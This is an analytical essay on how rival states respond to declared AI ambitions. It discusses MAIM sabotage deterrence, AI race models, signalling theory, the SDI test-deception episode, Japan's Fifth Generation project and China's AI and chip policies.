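### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage is the most debated AI countermeasure. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They believe that an attempt to monopolize superintelligence would provoke other countries to disable it, and that governments can use this threat as a deterrent.

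The argument begins with one country approaching superintelligence before anyone else. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most likely route is to let AI systems carry out AI research without human help. The country's rivals would be in danger if it kept control of the superintelligence, because it could dominate them, and also if it lost control. They could not rely on its promises. But they could probably reach the project, because it would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and most laboratories have poor security.

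The rivals would therefore threaten to interfere, beginning with covert action and moving towards open attack if the project continued. The leader would expect this and either give up its bid for a monopoly or agree to inspections. Both sides could then develop AI more slowly, and each could see what the other was doing and stop it if necessary.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that others could regard an attempt to dominate through superintelligence as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They are describing the project itself, but publicly declaring dominance as the goal would make it harder for the leader to claim that its data centres had a peaceful purpose and would help a rival justify an attack.

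Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the odds of each. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 per cent. If it did, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these odds give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working as described. They also imply roughly a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. The odds are Delaney's personal guesses, but anyone who considers MAIM a low-risk way to keep the peace should consider the second figure as well as the first.

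### Whether the rival could see the danger in time

For MAIM to work, the rival has to know when to act. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis says he thinks this requirement is MAIM's main weakness. A threat needs a red line that the other side can understand and the threatening side can monitor. But AI research becomes automated gradually, and the same improvement that makes a model better at ordinary programming may also make it better at designing its successor. The leader could therefore advance in small steps, each seeming too minor to justify a war.

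Inspections would help, and supporters of MAIM hope the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a rival needs some way of seeing the project before it can make a believable threat to sabotage it. The Modern War Institute's essay notes that when the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result. Nobody has a comparable way to detect superintelligence.

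Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find the exact threshold. A rival could also use early, limited sabotage to warn the leader that it had gone too far. This is a fair reply to the complaint about precision, but it does less to solve the problem of detection, because a rival cannot punish something it has not noticed.

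Timing is just as much of a problem. Abecassis worries that automated research could produce a decisive advantage before anyone had time to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections this takes months to years. Mazarr doubts there will be a single decisive moment and expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps. Delaney notes that MAIM depends on progress being slow enough for China to notice but fast enough to give the United States a large advantage.

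### What sabotage would really cost

Even a well-timed attack might not achieve much. Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it, since developers can return to an earlier version of a model and spread their work among many sites. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both kept going, though he admits the sample is small.

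Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay would still be useful. The leader would have to spend money and time on protection, and a rival could use the delay to negotiate. On equipment costs alone, sabotage may pass Nitze's test very easily, because disrupting a data centre could cost far less than building one. But equipment is a small part of what the rival could lose. Suppose an attack costs the rival 1 unit and gains it a delay worth 20. If the attack also carries a 5 per cent risk of a war with losses of 1,000, the expected loss is 51, which is more than the delay is worth.

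Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think the risk would be high. They argue that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of important AI sites without nuclear weapons, and that uncertainty about the other side's progress would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence would create these fears with or without MAIM. They are right that governments could consider preventive attacks even if nobody had proposed a theory of them. But an official policy of attacking first would give each side more reason to prepare, which would make a mistaken report more dangerous.

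Mazarr also objects to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Cold War stability rested on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, whereas MAIM requires each side to leave its most valuable projects open to attack. He would rather make those projects hard to destroy and have both governments promise not to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks. If that is affordable, the leader can make sabotage much less attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja think protecting data centres would take so much time and effort that the leader would become less competitive. They also fear that rivals would see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

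The Soviet anti-satellite weapons seem like the closest precedent for MAIM, since they too would have disabled the threatening system instead of matching it. But Podvig describes no Soviet plan to attack American laboratories in peacetime. Moscow did not need one, because its weapons would have worked just as well after the United States had put a shield in orbit, so it could postpone most of the spending and any fighting. A government that relied on sabotage to stop a superintelligence would have to strike before the system was finished, while still unsure what the system could do.

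## What decides whether a rival concedes, races or counters

Much of the disagreement about whether a rival will concede, race or counter is about three quantities: how likely the capability is to arrive, how badly it would hurt the rival, and what the rival would have to give up for each response. Less of it is about how governments behave than it can seem, because a government that reasons in the same way can still choose a different response when these quantities change. The leader announces a capability mainly to change its rival's estimate of how likely that capability is to arrive.

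### The same choice with different numbers

Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that the capability arrives, and L the loss the rival would then suffer if it had done nothing. If the rival waits, its expected loss is pL. If it concedes, it loses a fixed amount, C, whether or not the capability arrives. If it races, it spends R on its own programme and avoids a share m of the loss, for an expected total of R + p(1 − m)L. If it counters, it spends K and avoids a share k of the loss, for an expected total of K + p(1 − k)L.

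All the figures in the table are invented. The loss is 100, racing costs 25 and avoids 60 per cent of the loss, and countering costs 5.

| Situation | Wait | Concede | Race | Counter | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is doubtful, countermeasures are good (p = 0.2, k = 0.8, C = 30) | 20 | 30 | 33 | 9 | Counter |
| Rival is convinced, countermeasures are good (p = 0.9, k = 0.8, C = 30) | 90 | 30 | 61 | 23 | Counter |
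| Rival is convinced, countermeasures are poor (p = 0.9, k = 0.3, C = 30) | 90 | 30 | 61 | 68 | Concede |
| As above, but the rival distrusts the leader (p = 0.9, k = 0.3, C = 80) | 90 | 80 | 61 | 68 | Race |

The rival doubts the capability in the first row and nearly expects it in the second, but countering gives it the smallest loss in both. Even if this rival were certain of the capability, it would not concede, because it would lose 30 by conceding and 25 by countering. A leader in this position therefore gains nothing by making its claims more convincing.

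In the last row, more convincing claims make things worse. A rival in that row should never concede. It should wait if its estimate of the chance of success is below about 17 per cent, counter if the estimate is between 17 and 67 per cent, and race if it is higher.

Most of the arguments about AI fit somewhere in this table. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be convincing and hard to counter, and he hopes a guarantee of non-interference will limit what a rival loses by conceding. James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that an AI lead could defeat a nuclear-armed country, thinks good countermeasures already exist. People who warn against racing would say that 25 greatly understates the harm a rival risks by racing, because it leaves out the danger of losing control of the AI.

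The formulas treat the rival government as a single decision-maker making one choice, but the Soviet government approved a programme to match SDI and later approved programmes to defeat it. R was partly income for the weapons ministries, so they could benefit greatly from a race that was a poor choice for the country. The formulas also treat p as fixed, although a rival that starts racing may frighten the leader into going faster.

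The most serious omission is a pre-emptive attack. With an expected cost of 55, it would be the lowest-cost choice in the last row. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) reviews earlier research on when states take this option. In one model it describes, by Bas and Coe, a strong state watches a weaker one arm. The strong state's estimate of how soon the weapon will be ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. If the same is true of AI, announcing a date could be more dangerous than announcing a goal. Reagan spoke of decades of work, which gave Moscow no reason to hurry.

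### Cheap talk and costly signals

A rival learns very little from a statement that a bluffer could make as easily. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that another government has a promising programme. Every government with such a programme would announce it, but so would 90 per cent of governments without one. After hearing an announcement, the rival should raise its estimate only to about 22 per cent. If the government does something that every government with a promising programme would do, but only 10 per cent of bluffers would, the estimate should rise to about 71 per cent. Political scientists call a statement that requires no sacrifice cheap talk, and an act that requires more sacrifice than most bluffers would accept a costly signal.

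In a 1997 article, Fearon distinguished two ways of sending a costly signal. A government can sink costs, for instance by spending money or moving troops before it knows how the other side will react. It can also tie its hands by making a public commitment that would hurt it at home if it backed down.

Reagan's speech was fairly close to cheap talk, since he ordered only an effort to define a research programme that night. The $1.4 billion that Congress later provided was a sunk cost, and Soviet planners began to include SDI in their estimates only around 1985, after the funding began, as the theory predicts. But there was also much less to estimate before then, so the delay does not prove that the money convinced them.

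Fearon's signals were meant to show what a government wants and how much it will give up to get it. They are much less useful for showing whether a machine will work. If a rival sees a 90 per cent chance that the leader is serious and a 20 per cent chance that a serious effort would succeed, p is 18 per cent. Proof that the leader is serious would raise p only to 20 per cent. To protect SDI, Reagan turned down a very large Soviet offer at Reykjavik. This was about as strong a signal of commitment as a president could give, but it gave the Soviets no information about whether lasers could destroy missiles.

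### Revealing a capability or hiding it

If a government reveals a secret capability, its rivals may find a way to defeat it, but if it keeps the secret, they will go on behaving as though the capability did not exist. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study how states handle this trade-off during long peacetime competitions. They conclude that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated, presumably because losing the secret then does less harm, or if the state doubts that the rival can counter it.

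Reagan had very little to lose by talking about SDI, because it was neither secret nor finished. But the risk of countermeasures made it a poor candidate for announcement. Soviet engineers already had ideas for getting past a shield, and announcing it decades before deployment gave them plenty of time to develop those ideas.

Research on business competition describes similar motives. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, a 2016 paper, lists several reasons why a company might publish information that helps its competitors. These include showing strength and commitment, and persuading cautious competitors to drop out, which is the commercial version of getting a rival to concede. But a disclosure can also make racing easier by showing competitors that something can be done and perhaps how to do it. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an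 exchange about Green and Long's article, discusses the risk that a revealed military technology will spread.

A rival also has to ask why the leader is revealing something now. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen identifies three reasons states may reveal secret capabilities during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. In the third case, revealing a frightening new weapon could be a sign that the government is in trouble.

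### What information does to a race

Formal models of AI races complicate the idea that two rivals might avoid a race neither could accept losing if they knew exactly how capable they both were. In the best-known model, the outcome was safer when the rivals did not know how capable they were.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

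When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

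With two teams, complete enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, a 33 per cent risk if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees another team close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

There is an exception when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with taking risks, because knowing each other's capabilities then makes teams safer than knowing only their own. If enmity (e) and the importance of capability (µ) are both 0.5, the risk for two teams is 67 per cent when they know each other's capabilities and 78 per cent when each knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50 per cent, when neither team knows even its own capability.

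Armstrong and colleagues assume that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In a preliminary draft, Emery and colleagues instead assume that a lead only makes victory more likely, by an amount that depends on what they call decisiveness. Their two competitors also draw their capabilities at random and trade safety against performance. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when races are very decisive. In less decisive races, they find that public knowledge is often safer.

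They explain this by two opposite effects. Competitors who discover that they are far apart have less reason to compete hard, while those who discover they are close may cut corners to get ahead. When luck plays a larger part in who wins, cutting corners gains less, and most competitors who know where they stand choose more safety, but those who know only their own capability are still willing to take risks. In Emery and colleagues' model, the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, which makes the race more dangerous, partly because each side can leave some of the safety work to the other.

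Two models examine whether competitors can stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies share the risk of a disaster, and when that risk is high compared with profits, each company would stop if and only if its rivals did. If companies cannot reliably see whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will give up first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries. It rates the winner's advantage from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything) and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. It also includes uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, because a leader who is sure of winning has more reason to race.

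Judging by these models, a declaration of dominance could do harm even if it reveals nothing about capabilities. If a rival concludes that the leader intends to dominate it, losing looks worse, which is what Armstrong and colleagues mean by enmity. In their model, with two ignorant teams and µ = 1, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50 per cent. The game is too simple for these figures to serve as forecasts, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

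However, whenever teams learn about each other in these cases, the information is true, whereas an announcement may be mistaken or dishonest. Emery and colleagues mention earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability and too little into safety. They also suggest that American uncertainty about Germany's progress helped lead the builders of the atomic bomb to favour speed over caution. With SDI, the Soviet Union had to judge a claim about technology that did not exist.

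### What Moscow believed about SDI

Moscow had good technical advice from the Velikhov commission, which included officers and industry representatives as well as scientists. The commission did not expect even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. Podvig bases this date on a 2002 interview with a former official, N. N. Detinov, and a Soviet memo from December 1986. He does not cite the commission's own report, so the reasoning behind the date is missing.

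The Velikhov finding meant that the danger from SDI was distant. Reagan had said much the same himself when he warned that the work might not be complete by the end of the century. People often treat the finding as proof that Soviet leaders knew SDI was empty, but even a distant danger could matter to them, because the Soviet Union was already planning missiles that it expected to deploy in the mid-1990s and would presumably keep for years.

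Other advisers gave much earlier dates. Velikhov wrote in his memoir, which Yonas quotes, that Soviet negotiators and military experts were convinced the Americans would deploy space weapons by 1990. A briefing before Reykjavik predicted full-scale development of X-ray lasers and other exotic weapons in the second half of the 1990s. Reagan added to the confusion by claiming that a system could be ready to deploy "within a very few years". Ken Adelman, his arms control chief, thought this claim vastly exaggerated what SDI could do and must have confirmed Gorbachev's worst fears.

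Soviet officials did not agree about their own technology either. Gorbachev's advisers told him that the country was years behind in space-based defence. M. A. Gareev, a deputy head of the General Staff, said in 1998 that Soviet researchers had tested an X-ray laser successfully in the 1970s and were ahead of the Americans in many areas. V. Shlykov, a department head in military intelligence, later claimed that nobody had even considered a practical response to SDI, but the programmes of July 1985 show that he was wrong.

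Someone who accepted the Velikhov group's date could still reasonably worry. With the invented figures in the first row of the table, countering has a lower expected loss than waiting once p passes about 6 per cent, so it can make sense even when the danger probably won't arrive. Racing never makes sense on these figures, because countering has a lower expected loss at every value of p. The scientists' doubts are therefore consistent with the countermeasures, but the attempt to match SDI needs another explanation, such as the interests of the ministries.

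Westwick gives several reasons why scepticism about the technology did not calm Soviet leaders. The Americans had surprised them before, with weapons from the atomic bomb to the cruise missile. When Soviet leaders signed the 1972 treaty, they had accepted American arguments against missile defence, which the United States was now abandoning. They had also made great sacrifices to become America's military equal and did not want to fall behind again.

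Some Soviet officials also feared that lasers in orbit might attack the ground. In the model's terms, k was high against a shield but low against these lasers. One Soviet general said that an attack from space could come in nanoseconds, leaving the General Staff no time to decide. Nikolai Chervov, one of the strongest believers in this danger, ran the General Staff department that helped finalize arms control documents, so his beliefs could influence what Moscow demanded even if most scientists disagreed.

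Some scientists who doubted SDI also gave reasons to fear it. A study group under the physicist Roald Sagdeev and the defence analyst Andrei Kokoshin wrote in a 1983 draft that a space-based system could serve as a first-strike weapon. The group's published 1984 report had a chapter on attacking ground targets and said beam weapons would be especially good at blinding command centres. Sagdeev later said of his country's reaction, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it."

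Velikhov, Chervov, Baklanov and Gorbachev had different estimates of p and disagreed about what they stood to lose, so asking whether "Moscow" believed in SDI is misleading. An announcement doesn't have to convince the best-informed people in a rival government if it convinces those who draft its demands or build its weapons.

### The 1984 test and the plan to deceive Moscow

A successful test should convince a rival more than a speech would, if the rival trusts the test. The Army began the Homing Overlay Experiment in 1977, six years before SDI. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), a history from the Army's missile defence command, describes an interceptor that found its target with an infrared sensor and opened a 13-foot net of spokes just before impact. The first three tests were not fully successful. In the fourth, on 10 June 1984, the interceptor hit a mock warhead above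 the Pacific at a combined speed of more than four miles a second.

Nine years later, four former Reagan administration officials told the New York Times that the project had rigged this test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, they said that the project had fed Moscow "half-truths and lies", which helped persuade it to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response, and that the false information also reached Congress. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary at the time of the test, called the idea of a deception programme "quite absurd", according to The Independent. In *Defense Department Report, Thursday, September 9* (1993), Les Aspin, then defence secretary, said that the Pentagon had reported the test results accurately, but that officials had tried to mislead Soviet intelligence about how well SDI worked.

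Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office reported in July 1994 that there really had been a plan to make near misses look like hits, to influence Soviet perceptions and the arms talks. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their results, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Some of the deception equipment stayed on the target afterwards but did not interfere with the interceptor.

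GAO concluded that the hit in the fourth test was genuine. The interceptor steered itself with its infrared sensor, and the collision, not an explosive charge, destroyed the target. The target carried a radar beacon, but The Eagle quotes the investigators as saying that the interceptor had no receiver for it. The project had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to detect, which GAO considered reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform. The Pentagon did not tell Congress about this change or about the deception plan.

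So nobody faked a hit, and the claim that deception cost Moscow tens of billions of dollars is also doubtful. Podvig found that few of the Soviet anti-SDI projects were new and that the ones that went beyond paper plans were cheap. GAO's investigation can't settle this because it covered the tests and what officials told Congress, not the Soviet reaction. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses the Homing Overlay tests as an example of how governments can reveal capabilities for strategic advantage, but they are a better example of trying to do this than of succeeding.

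The plan could also have made honest tests less useful as signals. In the earlier example, an act that only 10 per cent of bluffers would imitate raised the rival's estimate from 20 to 71 per cent. If half of bluffers could fake a test convincingly, a successful test should raise it only to 33 per cent. A leader who expects to have something real to show later therefore has a selfish reason not to fake a test now. It is also hard to deceive a rival with a public test without deceiving one's own legislature. By 1993, American law required the Pentagon to notify Congress before it spread false information about such tests.

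### Whether uncertainty made Moscow easier to bargain with

Uncertainty about SDI gave Moscow reason both to seek limits on the programme and to keep its missiles. A government that wants to be sure 100 of its warheads would get through a defence needs about 111 if it knows the defence will stop 10 per cent of them, and 500 if it knows the defence will stop 80 per cent. If it doesn't know which figure is right, it will probably keep 500, even if it thinks 10 per cent is much more likely. A promise to limit the defence would let it give up nearly 400 warheads safely, so it has strong reason to seek that promise and good reason to keep the warheads without it.

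A Soviet proposal from 1984 fits this reasoning. At a General Staff meeting on 27 October, shortly before Moscow agreed to resume talks, someone suggested that any agreed missile cuts should wait until the two sides had also settled the question of space weapons. Podvig, who takes this account from a negotiator's memoir, thinks the Soviet Union was fully prepared to delay reductions until Washington reconsidered missile defence.

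Westwick accepts that the Soviet fixation on SDI gave American negotiators more leverage. He uses "vaporware", a term for software that a company advertises but has not produced, to describe how SDI could be useful without existing. Reykjavik partly supports him, because Moscow made its largest conditional offers there while it was still very worried about the programme. But such leverage depends on the leader being willing to trade, and Reagan was unwilling to trade SDI.

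By 1987, Soviet specialists knew in detail what the American systems were supposed to do and used that information to judge which countermeasures would work. Podvig argues that this knowledge gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue cuts, but the formal plans came too late to explain why Gorbachev first dropped the link between arms cuts and limits on SDI. The evidence better supports the conclusion that uncertainty about SDI made Moscow more eager to bargain for limits on it and less willing to reduce its strategic forces without them.

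## How rivals have responded to declared AI goals

Governments have announced ambitious goals in computing and AI several times since 1981, and their rivals have usually responded with programmes of their own. In most cases the rival already had other reasons to spend the money. China's largest recent effort, in computer chips, looks more like a response to American export controls than to anything American officials have declared about AI.

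### Japan's Fifth Generation project

At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year plan to develop a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had differed mainly in their electronics. The new machines would reason from stored knowledge, translate between languages and converse with their users. Like Reagan's speech 17 months later, the announcement set a goal that nobody knew how to reach. But Japan was an American ally competing for markets.

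In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a popular book warning that Japan might come to dominate computing. By early 1984, companies and governments in the United States and Europe had announced four large research programmes.

| Programme | Announced | Months after Tokyo | Funding | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (American companies) | August 1982 | 10 | Paid for by member companies | Japanese success in memory chips |
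| Alvey (Britain) | April 1983 | 18 | £350 million over five years | A weak British electronics industry |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency) | October 1983 | 24 | About $1 billion over ten years | Military demand |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | February 1984 | 28 | About 1.5 billion ECU over five years, half from industry | Talks with companies that began before the Tokyo conference |

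The clearest response was Britain's. British officials attended the Tokyo conference, and the government then set up the committee that recommended the Alvey programme. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in the same year as SDI but was separate from it, was less directly tied to the Japanese project. It had military goals: a self-driving vehicle, a computer assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders manage a naval battle. DARPA's managers already wanted to do more computing research, and the Japanese project helped them persuade Congress to pay for it.

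The plan was believable because Japanese companies had just taken much of the memory chip market from American ones. Foreign governments were therefore responding partly to products they could already buy. The same announcement from a country with a weaker electronics industry might have attracted very little attention.

The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, after Japan had spent roughly ¥54 billion (about $400 million). Its researchers had built working parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, and a programming language for them, but not a machine that could converse. Ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted a specialised one. The ministry gave the project's software away. DARPA didn't get the machine intelligence it had hoped for either, though its vehicle could follow a road slowly.

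Japan's competitors therefore spent several times as much as Japan did, partly in response to a goal that Japan never reached. They did not necessarily waste the money, since their programmes included useful work that the Japanese project left out, such as chips and software engineering. Still, the case supports the racing argument better than SDI does. Most of the responses came sooner than the Soviet programmes of July 1985, and the competitors had no equivalent to the cheap decoy, because a company cannot protect its sales by getting past a competitor's better computer.

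### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in all three games. Two months later China's State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion).

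AlphaGo was a company's demonstration, and it did not serve any goal the American government had declared. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called its victories China's "Sputnik moment", a popular comparison to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. China published its national AI plan, which covered industry, education and defence, two months after the 2017 match. That is very little time to write such a plan, so if AlphaGo influenced it, the 2016 match probably mattered more.

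China also had other reasons to act. It issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and that October the Obama administration published an AI research strategy that Chinese officials could study. Machine learning was also visibly improving quickly. AlphaGo may mostly have made the subject easier to explain to senior officials who knew Go but not computer science.

### The American reaction to the plan

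China's plan was also a declaration, and it alarmed Americans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing an AI race to 2017. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a privacy scandal and warned that restrictions on work such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. That August, Congress set up a National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending.

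The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The 2024 figure was still only about 0.2 per cent of the Pentagon's whole request. The increase came years after China published its AI plan, and after officials had seen language models improve a great deal. The Pentagon had begun Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, in April 2017, three months before the plan came out.

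Some of the loudest warnings came from companies that sold AI to the military. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Soviet weapons ministries used SDI in much the same way to seek funding. Transformer accepts that some of the Americans believed their warnings, and the same was probably true of some Soviet officials.

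The most important American response came in October 2022, when the Biden administration barred exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Transformer says officials acted partly out of worry that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. They also gave more immediate reasons, including the Chinese military's use of American technology. The controls were more like a countermeasure than an attempt to race, since they made China's goal harder to reach but did nothing to improve American AI.

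### The Beijing parade and Anduril's drones

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed several models of drones designed to fly themselves into battle alongside fighter jets. According to Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian in *US, China race to build AI weapons*, Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme was lagging and pressed American companies to speed up. In March 2026, the defence company Anduril began making similar-looking drones in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official told the reporters that the early start was part of an effort to close the gap with China.

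The parade can't explain most of what Anduril did, even though the company responded quickly, in six months. The Air Force had chosen Anduril in April 2024 to develop a drone of this kind, and the company had announced the Ohio factory in January 2025. The parade may have brought production forward by three months. As with Kontakt, the Soviet anti-satellite rocket, a rival's hardware seems to have sped up a project that engineers had already prepared.

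A parade also shows only that a government has built an aircraft, not how well the aircraft can fly itself or fight. Frenkel and colleagues write that it is unclear who leads in autonomous weapons, because budgets are secret and many programmes are still in development. Intelligence officers in all the main countries watch rival countries' factories, displays and arms deals for clues. Amid this uncertainty, even a partial demonstration can seem alarming. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes more than $13 billion for autonomous systems.

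### What China is trying to build

Most public evidence suggests that Chinese policy has kept to its earlier course despite American talk of AGI and AI dominance since November 2024. If that talk had started a race, Chinese policy should have moved towards building AGI.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. They want to use AI in factories, hospitals, scientific research and government offices. Their main programme, AI Plus, appeared in the premier's annual report in March 2024, eight months before an American congressional commission recommended an AGI project. The detailed guidelines of August 2025 set targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

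Chan acknowledges that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, but they have much less money to pursue it. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. When Chan testified, the four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone.

The clearest sign of interest in AGI among China's top leaders also came before the American declarations. In April 2023, the Politburo told officials to take the development of AGI seriously, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had appeared five months earlier. As with AlphaGo, a working product is more likely to have prompted the response than an American official's statement of intent.

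China's most visible response to the White House's AI Action Plan was diplomatic. Three days after the White House published the plan in July 2025, China released its own plan for international AI governance and proposed a new organisation for cooperation. Beijing had almost certainly prepared both for a conference already scheduled in Shanghai, but the American plan let China present itself, by contrast, as the country that wanted to share the technology.

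Still, AI Plus, China's policy of spreading AI through the economy, does not prove that the country's leaders don't want AGI. Chan lists scarce chips, scarce capital and official priorities among the reasons Chinese developers focus on efficiency and adoption. If scarcity is the main reason, Beijing might become more interested in very large models once it has the chips to train them. Beijing would also leave any secret military project out of AI Plus.

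China's low orders for American chips are harder to reconcile with a crash programme. Washington allows some Chinese companies to buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor, under licence. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders". A government that expected a short and decisive race would presumably want every good chip it could get. The low orders make more sense if Beijing cares most about ending its dependence on American suppliers, and Bessent explained them the same way.

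### Separating declarations from export controls

China is making an urgent national effort in semiconductors, which Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like", the same phrase the American commission used for its AGI proposal. Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Chinese manufacturers hoped to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

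Chan traces the acceleration to two sets of American actions. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. The Biden administration then added export controls in October 2022 and 2023. Chinese leaders had wanted a strong chip industry for decades and had set ambitious targets in 2014, but after these measures they tried to localise nearly the whole supply chain.

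The order of events favours Chan's explanation, because the export controls came before the American talk of an AGI project. The controls could also change Chinese behaviour even if nobody in Beijing believed American claims about AI, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to look for another supplier. A declaration, by contrast, can change a rival's behaviour only by changing what its leaders expect.

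Chinese complaints support the same conclusion. At US-Chinese talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай*, a Bulgarian report based on Chinese state radio. China was still objecting on 1 December 2026, when a commerce ministry spokesperson accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI with new rules on advanced chips and on remote access to computing power abroad, according to 蕭's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. The consistency is notable, though governments don't always complain about what worries them most.

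Even so, the declarations and the controls are partly connected. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The chip controls followed three weeks later. Chinese leaders then had good reason to believe Sullivan, and his speech suggested that the controls would last. Together, the speech and the controls would encourage a Chinese official to invest in domestic factories that might take ten years to pay off.

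The controls seem to have caused most of the acceleration, but the declarations may have made China less willing to rely on American chips again. This would help explain the low orders for the H200. A Chinese company that has lost access once has little reason to build its business on a licence that Washington could withdraw.

### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, and his co-authors argue that the American story of an AI race with China goes well beyond the evidence. They say it may rest on basic misunderstandings of China's aims for AI, Transformer reports. Technology companies have used the story to seek military contracts and resist regulation, and it has made international cooperation harder. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, describes its political appeal in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get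 it done."

Companies can profit from a true claim, so their motives are weak evidence about China. Evidence on Chinese policy is more useful, and it mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on AGI. Transformer discloses that its main funder financed some of the organisations that shaped the Biden administration's policy. The article criticises those organisations' influence, so the funding is no obvious reason to distrust it.

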